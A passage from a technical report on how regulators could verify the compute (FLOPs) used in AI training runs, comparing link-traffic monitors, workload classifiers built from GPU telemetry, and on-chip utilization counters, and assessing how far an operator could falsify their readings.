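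It would also need much finer timing than Alibaba's records have. With one 2,048-token sequence per micro-batch, each tensor-parallel all-reduce sends about 50 MB per GPU, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds at the 1,500 gigabits per second that Li and colleagues measured on their fastest machines. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that existing taps can timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits per second, but tensor-parallel traffic normally stays on NVLink inside the server. In Li and colleagues' experiments, tensor-parallel traffic made up more than 99% of the total, so a monitor on the network between servers would have missed nearly everything.

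The formulas may also be inaccurate. *Understanding LLM Communication* (Borzyk, 2026), a master's thesis from Heidelberg, compared them with measured traffic in NVIDIA's Megatron training software. The data-parallel formula was very accurate, but the tensor-parallel and expert-parallel formulas predicted too little traffic because they leave out some synchronization and routing. A verifier who divided the observed traffic by the predicted traffic per token would then overestimate the number of tokens, and therefore the FLOPs. The tensor-parallel result conflicts with the close match that Li and colleagues found, so a verifier would have to test the formulas on the software in use.

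Engineers who calculate a job's FLOP rate normally get the missing facts from the operator. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, combines the declared model architecture, batch size, sequence length, and job type (training or inference) with the measured step time. Of these, a coarse traffic record directly supplies only the step time. Even with a full description, the count can still be wrong, as it was for the 288-GPU job that Pedersen and colleagues describe.

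Traffic timing can slightly tighten the upper bound on operations obtained by multiplying peak rate by elapsed time. GPUs usually can't compute while they wait for a tensor-parallel all-reduce, and these all-reduces took 10–45% of each step in Li and colleagues' experiments. Subtracting that time would reduce the bound by the same percentage. If the operator had found a way to compute during the all-reduces, the reduced bound would be wrong.

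### Recognizing training from a chip's sensors

Many proposed rules restrict training but allow inference, so a verifier may want to know what kind of work a chip is doing before asking how much. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether routine readings from NVIDIA chips are enough to identify the kind of work. They sampled nine signals once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the bytes sent and received over PCIe.

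Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre accelerator. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, the software was designed to disguise the workload. They calculated 166 statistics for each 30-second window and gave them to a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees. On runs it had not learned from, the forest correctly classified 98.2% of the windows as training or not. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training.

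The classifier had more trouble recognizing disguises that were missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguised runs into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after removing that family from the training data. Accuracy averaged 92.2% and fell below 90% for five families. It was lowest, from 43% to 87%, for disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's internal workings. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it recognized further examples every time, so its performance depends heavily on whether the verifier has anticipated the operator's method.

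Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several GPUs, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging for a verifier because large training runs need many GPUs. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the disguises were implemented in ordinary training software rather than custom code for the chip. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings.

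The results give little evidence about link traffic alone. PCIe supplied 26 of the 117 basic statistics, plus one combined total, but Rahman and Tajdari do not report how accuracy changes without them. The statistics that look for repeating patterns use GPU utilization, power and memory, so the classifier never directly measures how regularly PCIe bursts repeat. Rahman and Tajdari write that it learned to recognize NVLink exchanges during training, but none of the nine signals counts NVLink bytes, so it must have detected them through their effects on other readings. A link monitor would have only the two PCIe signals from this set, though it could add NVLink counts.

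### Why a label is not a count

The classifier outputs a probability that the chip is training. It should label a chip "training" whether the chip trains at 6.5% of its peak or at 39%. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari designed for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference ignores the average levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Ignoring these averages makes the classifier harder to fool, because an operator can imitate a typical level, but it removes some of the readings that would be most useful for estimating how much the chip computed.

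Knowing that a job is training also does little to narrow its arithmetic intensity, the ratio of operations to bytes needed to convert bytes into FLOPs. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on a version of the H100, and 101 of them had an intensity within the range of their training runs. Because of this overlap, a verifier can't recognize training from its arithmetic intensity.

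A workload label can still help lower an upper bound on training FLOPs. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows what its chips were doing to argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Classification could help account for some of those hours. The earlier bound for a thousand H100s running for 30 days in BF16 was 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs. If the chips did only inference and the classifier wrongly flagged it as training 3.1% of the time, about 22,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. At peak speed, those hours allow 7.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a thirtieth of the original bound. Classification lowers the bound by ruling out hours, but the FLOPs for the remaining hours are still calculated from the chip's peak rate.

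The smaller bound is valid only if the classifier misses very little training. Against the hardest family of disguises, it detected 43% of training on average, so the hours it cleared could contain more training than the hours it flagged. Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify a well-resourced state's workloads from outside measurements. They thought it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples of the workloads in use.

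## On-chip counters: how they count operations and how accurate they are

Counters on the compute die can provide the number of operations a chip performed, which the label "training" leaves open. For jobs on 768 or more GPUs, NVIDIA's engineers found that an estimate from two such counters differed from the training software's figure by 2–12% on average, depending on the size of the job. That is well within the European Commission's 30% margin. But converting the readings into FLOPs requires knowing the numeric format, and a wrong assumption about it can make the total wrong by a factor of two, four or even eight.

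### Counting instructions with a profiler

The most exact count comes from a profiler. An engineer multiplies the number of instructions it records by the FLOPs in each. For the matrix units, this multiplier depends on the chip and on what counts as one instruction. Yang and colleagues used 512 FLOPs for the V100, while Prashanthi and colleagues used 2,048 for the newer RTX 3090. Pedersen and colleagues give 8,192 for the V100, because they treat the multiplication of two 16 × 16 tiles as a single instruction. This equals sixteen of the 512-FLOP instructions, so a verifier who counted the smaller instructions but multiplied by 8,192 would overstate the total sixteenfold.

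With the right multiplier, the count is almost exact. For one family of NVIDIA's matrix kernels, Pedersen and colleagues calculated the FLOPs from the tile sizes in each kernel's name, and the profiler's count agreed to within 1,000 FLOPs in every case they tested. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs, so an error of 1,000 would be less than one part in a hundred million.

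The drawback is that counting many kinds of event is slow. A GPU can record only a few kinds at once, so a profiler such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute runs each kernel several times to count them all. An engineer tuning one program can tolerate the delay, but it makes the method unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

One oversight method, sept-usc's *Wave*, nevertheless uses Nsight Compute. Wave is the software for a paper accepted at the 2026 ASPLOS conference on computer systems, and it is meant to check a language model's size without revealing the model. When a cloud provider claims to serve a model of at least a certain size, Wave searches for a smaller model that would also fit the counter readings, and the claim holds if there is none. The tests ran on an H100 and two consumer GPUs, with the claimed minimum set 25% below and 25% above the true size. Each run generated only two tokens.

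Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters per kernel and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier could instead profile one training step in a thousand, which would add about 1–5% to the running time. The count would be exact for the profiled steps, but the verifier would have to assume that the other 999 were similar.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

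Data centres usually use activity counters instead, which record the fraction of time each part of the chip is busy. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads them once a second by default, or up to ten times a second, with little effect on the running program.

The most familiar reading, "GPU utilization", is a very poor measure of arithmetic. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a documentation page for cluster software, defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels were executing. A kernel that only copies data for an hour produces a reading of 100% but no FLOPs. A kernel that keeps only one of the H100's 132 multiprocessors busy also produces a reading of 100%, although the chip is then doing less than 1% of the arithmetic it could.

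DCGM also reports multiprocessor activity, which would be about 0.8% for the one-multiprocessor kernel. But NVIDIA's documentation for these readings, *Profiling*, states that a multiprocessor counts as active even when its work is waiting for data from memory, so the copying kernel could still score close to 100%.

Matrix-unit activity is much closer to a FLOP count. It is the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix units were busy, averaged over the chip. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors were busy all the time or that all of them were busy a fifth of the time, but the number of operations is the same in both cases.

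A DCGM record can have gaps. On some GPUs, the software cannot collect every reading at once, so it alternates between groups of counters and each reading covers only part of the time. DCGM also conflicts with profilers such as Nsight Compute, so an engineer has to pause DCGM's collection for the whole server before using one, and the readings are blank until collection resumes. To keep an upper bound valid, a verifier would have to assume that the chips ran at full speed during the gap.

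The same software also counts bytes on the links. According to NVIDIA, the PCIe figure includes protocol headers but the NVLink figure does not, so a verifier would have to allow for this difference when comparing either figure with an external link monitor's readings.

### Overall FLOP Utilization

A busy matrix unit does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but the number of cycles per second varies because the chip slows its clock to limit power and heat. Pedersen and colleagues therefore combine two readings in a measure they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

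OFU = matrix-unit activity × clock speed / maximum clock speed

Suppose an H100's matrix units are active in 50% of cycles and its clock averages 1,500 MHz. The maximum clock for its matrix units in 16-bit formats is 1,830 MHz.

1. OFU is 0.50 × 1,500/1,830, or 41%.
2. The chip's peak at the maximum clock is 989 TFLOP/s, as calculated earlier.
3. Multiplying the two gives 405 TFLOP/s, or 1.46 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour.

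The maximum clock appears in both OFU and the peak, so it cancels if the verifier uses the same value for both. This is easy to get wrong on an H100 because most of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and only the matrix units' low-precision work has the lower limit. Dividing by 1,980 MHz and then multiplying by the published peak would make the result 7.6% too low. For the GB200, which uses NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues found no published limit specific to the matrix units. They used the general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the published peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

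An example in NVIDIA's documentation shows why the clock speed matters when estimating FLOP/s. A test program on an A100 kept matrix-unit activity at about 93% and achieved about 253 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s by 93% gives 290 TFLOP/s, which is 15% too high, presumably because the chip's clock was running at about 1.23 GHz instead of its maximum of 1.41 GHz.

### Why a total in FLOPs needs the numeric format

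OFU does not depend on the numeric format, because the counter records only whether the matrix units are busy. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether chips are idle. But the units perform more operations per busy cycle in smaller formats, so the same OFU corresponds to different FLOP totals depending on the format. The table gives the FLOPs that one GPU performs in an hour at an OFU of 25%. TF32 is an NVIDIA format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision.

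| Format | H100 peak, TFLOP/s | H100, FLOPs in an hour | GB200 peak per GPU, TFLOP/s | GB200, FLOPs in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 495 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 1,250 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 989 | 8.9 × 10^17 | 2,500 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| FP8 | 1,978 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5,000 | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| NVFP4 | – | – | 10,000 | 9.0 × 10^18 |

Pedersen and colleagues observed this effect in a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, but the engineers switched to BF16 alone several times while looking for faults. The FLOP rate stayed roughly constant, while OFU rose because the matrix units needed more cycles for the same number of operations. A verifier who multiplied OFU by a fixed peak FLOP rate would have concluded that the chips were doing more arithmetic.

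The difference could decide whether a run crosses a legal threshold. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 711 hours of this run and published OFU only in relative terms. If OFU had averaged 25%, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOPs in BF16, just under the European threshold of 10^25, but 2.0 × 10^25 in FP8 and 3.9 × 10^25 in NVFP4.

When a job mixes formats, the verifier needs the share of each. If F_i is the number of FLOPs in format i and P_i is the chip's peak in that format, the effective peak is

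P = ΣF_i / Σ(F_i / P_i)

On a GB200, a job that does half of its FLOPs in BF16 and half in NVFP4 has an effective peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s. This is below the simple average of 6,250 because the BF16 half takes four times as long as the NVFP4 half and so accounts for 80% of the busy cycles.

Other counters give some information about the number format. On the H100 and later chips, an NVIDIA monitoring interface called GPM reports matrix-unit activity separately for integer, double-precision and half-precision work (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*). The paper lists no separate entry for FP8 or NVFP4. The operator's declaration may not establish which format the hardware used either, because it can differ from the format in the program. Pedersen and colleagues note that NVIDIA's matrix library may carry out a TF32 multiplication with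 kernels that rely heavily on FP16 instructions.

NVIDIA's documentation defines matrix-unit activity to include integer instructions, so a chip that runs a model in 8-bit integers can have a high OFU without performing any floating-point operations on its matrix units. The verifier would have to subtract the integer operations for the European threshold, but not for California's, because California's law counts them too.

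### Sources of error in OFU

Padding is an error only when the goal is to measure model FLOPs, because hardware FLOPs include it. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added about 5% on average, and up to about 12%, for large matrices of random size, compared with the 2–3% average for well-aligned ones.

Even a matrix that fits its tiles exactly can need padding, because recent kernels process tiles in clusters. Suppose each tile covers 256 rows and 160 columns of the result, and the kernel processes tiles in pairs along the rows. A result with 4,352 rows fills exactly 17 tiles, but the kernel has to process 18, which adds 5.9% to the operations. If the result has 4,096 columns, the kernel needs 26 tiles to cover them. Those tiles span 4,160 columns, which adds another 1.6%. Together, these make the chip perform about 7.5% more FLOPs than the mathematics requires.

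Clock readings are noisier than activity readings because each clock reading is a snapshot, while the hardware averages matrix-unit activity over the whole interval. While an H100 repeatedly multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, its clock ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz with a mean of 1,352 MHz, so a single snapshot could have been from 11% too low to 15% too high. The errors mostly cancel over time. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, with OFU at about 55%, readings every 30 seconds gave an average OFU accurate to within 0.22 percentage points with 95% confidence. Readings every five seconds narrowed this to 0.07 points.

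That test kept the chip busy throughout, and a chip that stops and starts is harder to measure. Suppose the matrix units run without interruption at 1,800 MHz for half of an interval, and the chip then idles at 345 MHz. The matrix units are active for 84% of the cycles but only 50% of the time, because the clock runs faster in the busy half. Multiplying 84% by the average clock of about 1,070 MHz gives the right FLOP rate. Multiplying it by a single snapshot of the clock gives a result 68% too high if the snapshot falls in the busy half and 68% too low if it falls in the idle half. A verifier therefore needs either many snapshots or a count of elapsed cycles.

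OFU also leaves out work on the ordinary arithmetic units. This hardly matters for language models, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the FLOPs in a transformer layer. But a program that avoided the matrix units could perform up to 67 TFLOP/s on an H100, or 2.4 × 10^17 FLOPs in an hour, with an OFU of zero. A verifier can check for such programs because DCGM has separate activity counters for 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic on the ordinary units. The 32-bit counter includes some integer work, so it would overestimate FLOPs.

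### Tests on matrix multiplication

To measure the combined error, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix products of random dimensions for each of seven combinations of GPU and format. They repeated each product for five minutes while reading the counters 10,000 times a second. They compared OFU with the true utilization, calculated from the matrix dimensions and the measured speed. They then used the profiler to count the FLOPs in a single run of each product, and corrected OFU for the padding.

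| GPU and format | Mean error of OFU, points | Mean error after correction, points | OFU within 2 points | Corrected OFU within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
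| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains nearly all of the error in FP16 and FP8. The two counters therefore measure hardware FLOPs to within a small fraction of a percentage point of peak when the format is known and the readings are frequent. Correcting for padding helped much less on the GB200, where the corrected figures were about one percentage point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that reading the counters so often caused the shortfall.

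A verifier could rarely make the correction in practice because it requires a profiler run for every matrix shape in the program. The uncorrected figures are therefore a better guide to the accuracy a verifier could expect, and most are within two points.

### Tests on training jobs

Matrix products are easy to check because the right answer is known. For real training, Pedersen and colleagues could only compare OFU with the MFU reported by the training software, and either figure might be wrong. They collected 608 jobs that one NVIDIA research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and had 80 configurations.

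MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%, but the two differed by an average of 6.2 points on individual jobs, with a correlation of 0.53. Pedersen and colleagues traced some of the largest differences to faulty FLOP formulas in the training software, which affected 82 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78, but 16.7% of jobs still differed by more than ten points. A ten-point difference is about 40% of a typical MFU of 25%.

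The table includes all 608 jobs. The last column is the average difference divided by the average MFU, so that it can be compared with the 30% legal margin.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean MFU | Mean difference, points | Difference as a share of MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
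| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

The two measures agree much better for the largest jobs, but those jobs may not be independent tests. The MFU of the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs varied by only about 0.1 points, so they were probably repeated runs of nearly the same program. The 16-GPU jobs also resemble one another. For these, the two measures consistently differed by close to 12 points, which suggests a systematic error in one of them rather than random noise.

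The 6,144-GPU run is stronger evidence because the engineers followed it for about a month and knew the mix of formats. The correlation between OFU and MFU was 0.72 at individual moments and 0.98 when averaged over each of the run's 174 jobs, as one would expect if most of the disagreement came from clock snapshots and brief changes in the workload. The two measures agreed to within one point on average, both in mixed formats and in BF16 alone.

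### Errors in the training software's own figures

Pedersen and colleagues describe three cases in which OFU led them to a problem in the software's FLOP count.

The 288-GPU job mentioned earlier, with an MFU of 54% and an OFU of 26%, was training a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. The model shrank each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the formula for MFU counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. With the right formula, MFU fell to 18%. The counter-based OFU was much closer to this corrected figure but still 39% above it, a wider gap than the usual padding for large matrices would explain.

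Another group of jobs trained an 8-billion-parameter model that combined several kinds of layer. The software could not distinguish between them, so it counted every layer as a standard transformer layer. The resulting MFU was 24.5%, compared with an OFU of 15.6%. After the engineers corrected the formula, later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of about 18% and an OFU of about 18.6%.

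In the third case, the software's figure was too low. A video-generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the MFU to 33%. The gap was partly a matter of definition, since 26% was a reasonable figure for model FLOPs, which exclude recomputation, and 34% was reasonable for hardware FLOPs, which include it.

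These errors matter for regulation because the Commission lets developers calculate training compute from a model's architecture. A developer who used the first job's original formula in good faith would report about three times the true figure. Comparing the reported figure with a counter's reading would expose the mistake.

OFU can also reveal when a job is running far more slowly than it should. During the training of a robot-control model on 256 H100s, someone had left on a debugging option that made the GPUs exchange extra messages through their host processors. The matrix units spent most of each step waiting, and OFU rose 2.5-fold once the engineers removed the option. This fault would mislead a verifier who estimated FLOPs from link traffic, because it added traffic without adding useful arithmetic. A verifier who multiplied the running time by a normal rate of work would have overestimated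 the FLOPs by a factor of 2.5.

### Independent checks and other manufacturers

Five NVIDIA employees wrote the OFU paper, and NVIDIA makes the chips, the counters and much of the software in the tests. The training jobs were also NVIDIA's own, and the NVFP4 measurements used an internal program. A verifier would want outsiders to repeat the work, although these ties don't make the results wrong and the paper reports several cases in which the measures disagreed.

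In the closest independent check, Wassermann and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared GPM readings on H100s with those from the profiler Nsight Compute for three scientific applications. The raw readings differed from the profiler's by an average of 28.4 percentage points for multiprocessor utilization and 8.7 points for occupancy, which measures how many threads each multiprocessor is holding. The differences arose mainly because the readings are fractions of clock cycles and change when the clock slows down. Correcting for clock speed and idle time reduced the differences to 2.3 and 1.0 points.

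They did not make the same comparison for matrix-unit activity, but they noticed that it sometimes exceeded the share of time in which the GPU was running anything, so it too seems to depend on the clock. This supports the clock term in OFU, but no one outside NVIDIA has published a test of how accurate the matrix-unit reading is. Wassermann and colleagues saw no conflict with profilers when they used GPM, which is a practical advantage over DCGM. GPM calculates each reading from counters that run continuously, so it includes short bursts of work between readings.

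Counters can also give impossible readings. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, describes a GPU divided into two partitions, one of which had a reading of 129% for multiprocessor activity. The true figure cannot exceed 100%, so a verifier would have to test the readings on partitioned chips before relying on them. Independent researchers can sometimes use counters to work out what a chip is doing. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Trippel and colleagues, 2026) compared an Intel processor's noisy readings with models of its memory system and found several features that Intel had not documented.

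There is less evidence for other manufacturers' chips. The OFU calculation should work on any accelerator that reports its clock speed and how often its matrix units are busy, if the manufacturer also publishes the number of operations per cycle. AMD's own tools report utilization, and Omnia collects it every ten seconds, but if that figure only measures how often a kernel is running, it would have the same weakness as NVIDIA's. Google has published utilization benchmarks for its TPU v4 chips, but according to Pedersen and colleagues these rely on formulas for the model's arithmetic, not on hardware counters. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs and left AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium to future work. A verifier monitoring a mixed data centre would therefore need a new accuracy study for each of these.

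### The error against the legal margin

For a large language-model job in a known format, OFU can probably estimate hardware FLOPs well within the 30% margin. Padding does not affect hardware FLOPs, the ordinary arithmetic units add a fraction of a percent, and clock noise is small after an hour of regular readings. By comparison, if a verifier knew from link traffic only that chips were training with tensor parallelism, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 28.

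Model FLOPs are harder to estimate. Full recomputation raises the count from six FLOPs per parameter per token to eight, so a verifier who did not know about it would overestimate model FLOPs by 33%, before accounting for padding. That estimate would fall outside the margin. Asking the operator about recomputation could remove most of the error, if the operator answers honestly.

OFU and MFU agreed well for jobs on thousands of H100s, the only jobs that could reach 10^25 FLOPs within a few months. But a job on 256 H100s at the 20% utilization in the table would pass the lower European threshold of 10^23 in about 23 days, and the two measures differed by 45% on average for jobs in that size group. Until someone explains the difference, neither measure is reliable enough on its own for a job of that size.

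A verifier who does not know the format can still use OFU to calculate an upper bound by assuming the fastest format the chip supports. With an average OFU of 25%, the earlier FP8 limit for a thousand H100s over 30 days falls from 5.1 × 10^24 FLOPs to 1.3 × 10^24, or about 1.5 × 10^24 after adding the ordinary arithmetic units at full speed. If the chips were actually training in BF16, the matrix-unit figure would be twice the true number. That is too loose for a 30% margin but much tighter than peak rate multiplied by time.

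## Security analysis: whether counters can be trusted on an operator's own chip

An accurate counter is useful to a verifier only if the verifier receives the reading the chip produced. On NVIDIA's chips, readings pass through software on the operator's own server before anyone outside sees them. By late 2026 the chips could sign evidence of which firmware they were running, but in NVIDIA's monitoring service that signature did not cover the utilization readings. Confidential computing protects some of the software between the chip and the verifier, but NVIDIA turns the counters off in that mode.

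### From the register to the verifier

Suppose an H100's matrix units are busy for half of the clock cycles in some interval. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a page about its monitoring software, describes the path this figure takes. The driver gets it from the GPU and passes it to NVML, a library of monitoring functions. DCGM collects it from NVML, and a small program called an agent sends it over the network. The driver, NVML, DCGM and the agent all run on the operator's server.

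| Step | Who controls it | What would make it trustworthy | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter on the die | NVIDIA designs it, and the operator holds the chip | A package that resists or reveals tampering | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its protections |
| Firmware on the chip | NVIDIA writes and signs it | Proof of which version is running | Available |
| Driver and NVML | NVIDIA writes them, and the operator installs and runs them | A protected virtual machine that outsiders can check | Available, but with the counters off |
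| DCGM, agent and network | The operator | A signature that the chip adds before the reading reaches the server | Not part of NVIDIA's service |

The firmware is the best protected step. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the company, these chips run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. An outsider can check this through a procedure called attestation:

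1. The chip measures its firmware and configuration.
2. It signs the measurements with a private key that NVIDIA burned into it during manufacture.
3. The verifier checks the chip's certificate with NVIDIA, which confirms that the chip is genuine and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

A chip that passes attestation is genuine and runs unaltered firmware in a known configuration. But the signature does not cover what the chip's counters later record, and the operator reports those readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use, and that someone with administrative control of the server can alter or suppress its counters.

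Servers also have a second route for readings through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. It can normally get performance counters without going through the main operating system. This avoids relying on the driver, but the operator runs the controller too, so the readings still depend on the operator.

The firmware could close the gap by keeping a running total and signing it together with the chip's identity, the period covered and a fresh random number from the verifier. The random number would stop anyone from presenting an old report as new. The chip already has the key and the signed firmware, so this looks like a modest addition. Only NVIDIA could make it, because the chip accepts no one else's firmware. The verifier would then have to trust NVIDIA, and outsiders have trouble checking its work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu,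 Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### What NVIDIA already collects

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects most of what a verifier would want. The readings listed in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* include matrix-unit activity and clock speed (the two inputs to OFU), power, energy, and the bytes sent and received over PCIe and NVLink. Like the GPM interface, the service does not report matrix-unit work in FP8 or NVFP4 separately.

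The agent sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud, once a minute by default. Customers see graphs of utilization, temperature and power there, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days. NVIDIA's *Configuration* documents settings that let the customer choose how often the agent reports and which groups of readings it collects. This control is reasonable in a maintenance tool but is a weakness for a verifier. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what leaves their servers. A verifier, however, needs assurance that the operator is running that code unmodified.

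Fleet Intelligence includes daily or on-demand attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Hopper chips such as the H100, it offers only monitoring, although those chips support attestation in confidential computing.

NVIDIA first described the service as opt-in. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. The announcement followed news reports about smuggling and China's access to NVIDIA's chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The stated purpose is to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It does not include measuring how much the chips compute.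 A regulator could probably get utilization figures through the same agent without new hardware, but the figures would be only as trustworthy as the operator's server.

Operators also keep their own records. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Minerva platform, which connects readings from GPUs, networks and storage with the jobs that were running. Such a record could supply the layout that a link monitor lacks, if the operator agreed to share it.

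### Counters under confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on a server whose owner can't read the data. The program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the GPU and processor encrypt what they send each other. NVIDIA's H100 has three modes. With the protection off, the chip works normally. With it fully on, the hardware disables all performance counters. A third mode, for developers, follows the same workflow but keeps the counters available and relaxes some protections. The chip's attestation report shows when this mode is in use.

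NVIDIA disables the counters because they can reveal what a program is doing. The oversight tool Wave relies on this to check a model's size from counter readings alone, but the same readings would leak information about a secret model that a company runs on a rented GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, describes this restriction for both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It also limits the baseboard controller to basic health information. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* rule out profilers such as Nsight in Protected PCIe, a related mode for jobs on eight Hopper GPUs.

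NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how Vera Rubin extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Counters could leak secrets there too, so a verifier should plan for the same restriction unless NVIDIA documents an exception.

The restriction may come to affect many chips. NVIDIA reports that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed, so an operator could adopt the mode for ordinary commercial reasons and lose the counters without meaning to hide anything. The verifier currently cannot have both the counters and full protection for the software that reads them.

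A coarse signed total might get around this, because less detailed and less frequent readings can leak less. If a counter reports utilization to the nearest percentage point, each reading has 101 possible values and so carries at most 6.7 bits of information. Read once a second, the counter could leak up to about 24,000 bits an hour. One total per hour could leak up to 6.7 bits, and a month of hourly totals about 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example are more than 100 million times larger.

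Hourly totals would still disclose how busy the chip was and, over a training run, roughly how much computing the model took. Some companies would rather keep that last figure private, though the European threshold is based on it. The firmware would also have to fix the reporting periods in advance, so that an operator couldn't single out a short stretch of a customer's work. The 600-byte limit restricts only the amount of data, so a security test would have to determine whether those bytes could hold anything damaging.

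### Against a monitor on the links

A link monitor avoids most of these problems because the verifier can build it, seal it and test it by sending a known amount of data through it. It also keeps working under confidential computing. Blackwell encrypts both NVLink and PCIe traffic, but encryption leaves the length of each message almost unchanged. The verifier can still measure the traffic, but can't read the messages to learn what each one was for.

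Confidential computing can make the byte count more informative in one narrow case. When NVIDIA introduced the mode, it measured only about 4 GB/s between the host processor and an H100, because the processor's encryption was slow. If the chip spends its time multiplying large matrices that arrive over that link, the earlier ceiling of 100,000 FLOPs per byte limits it to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of the BF16 peak. The slow link does not limit a chip that keeps working on data it already holds.

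That exception is the monitor's basic weakness. An operator would find it hard to falsify the number of bytes, but a verifier can infer little about FLOPs from that number without knowing the layout. The counter measures something close to FLOPs, but its good results on large jobs came from tests in which nobody had a reason to interfere. Those results are very weak evidence that the counter can be trusted when the operator controls the reading and has something to hide. In that case, the verifier has to return to estimating FLOPs as peak rate multiplied by time.

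The link monitor and the chip's counters can check each other to a limited extent, because the chip's software also reports link bytes. A mismatch would suggest a fault or tampering. A match would support only the reported bytes, since the operator could report those honestly and still falsify matrix-unit activity. The comparison also has to account for packet headers, because the *Data Collection Rationale* includes them in the NVLink byte count, while NVIDIA's documentation for the same DCGM readings excludes them.

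### Measuring when neither host nor chip is trusted

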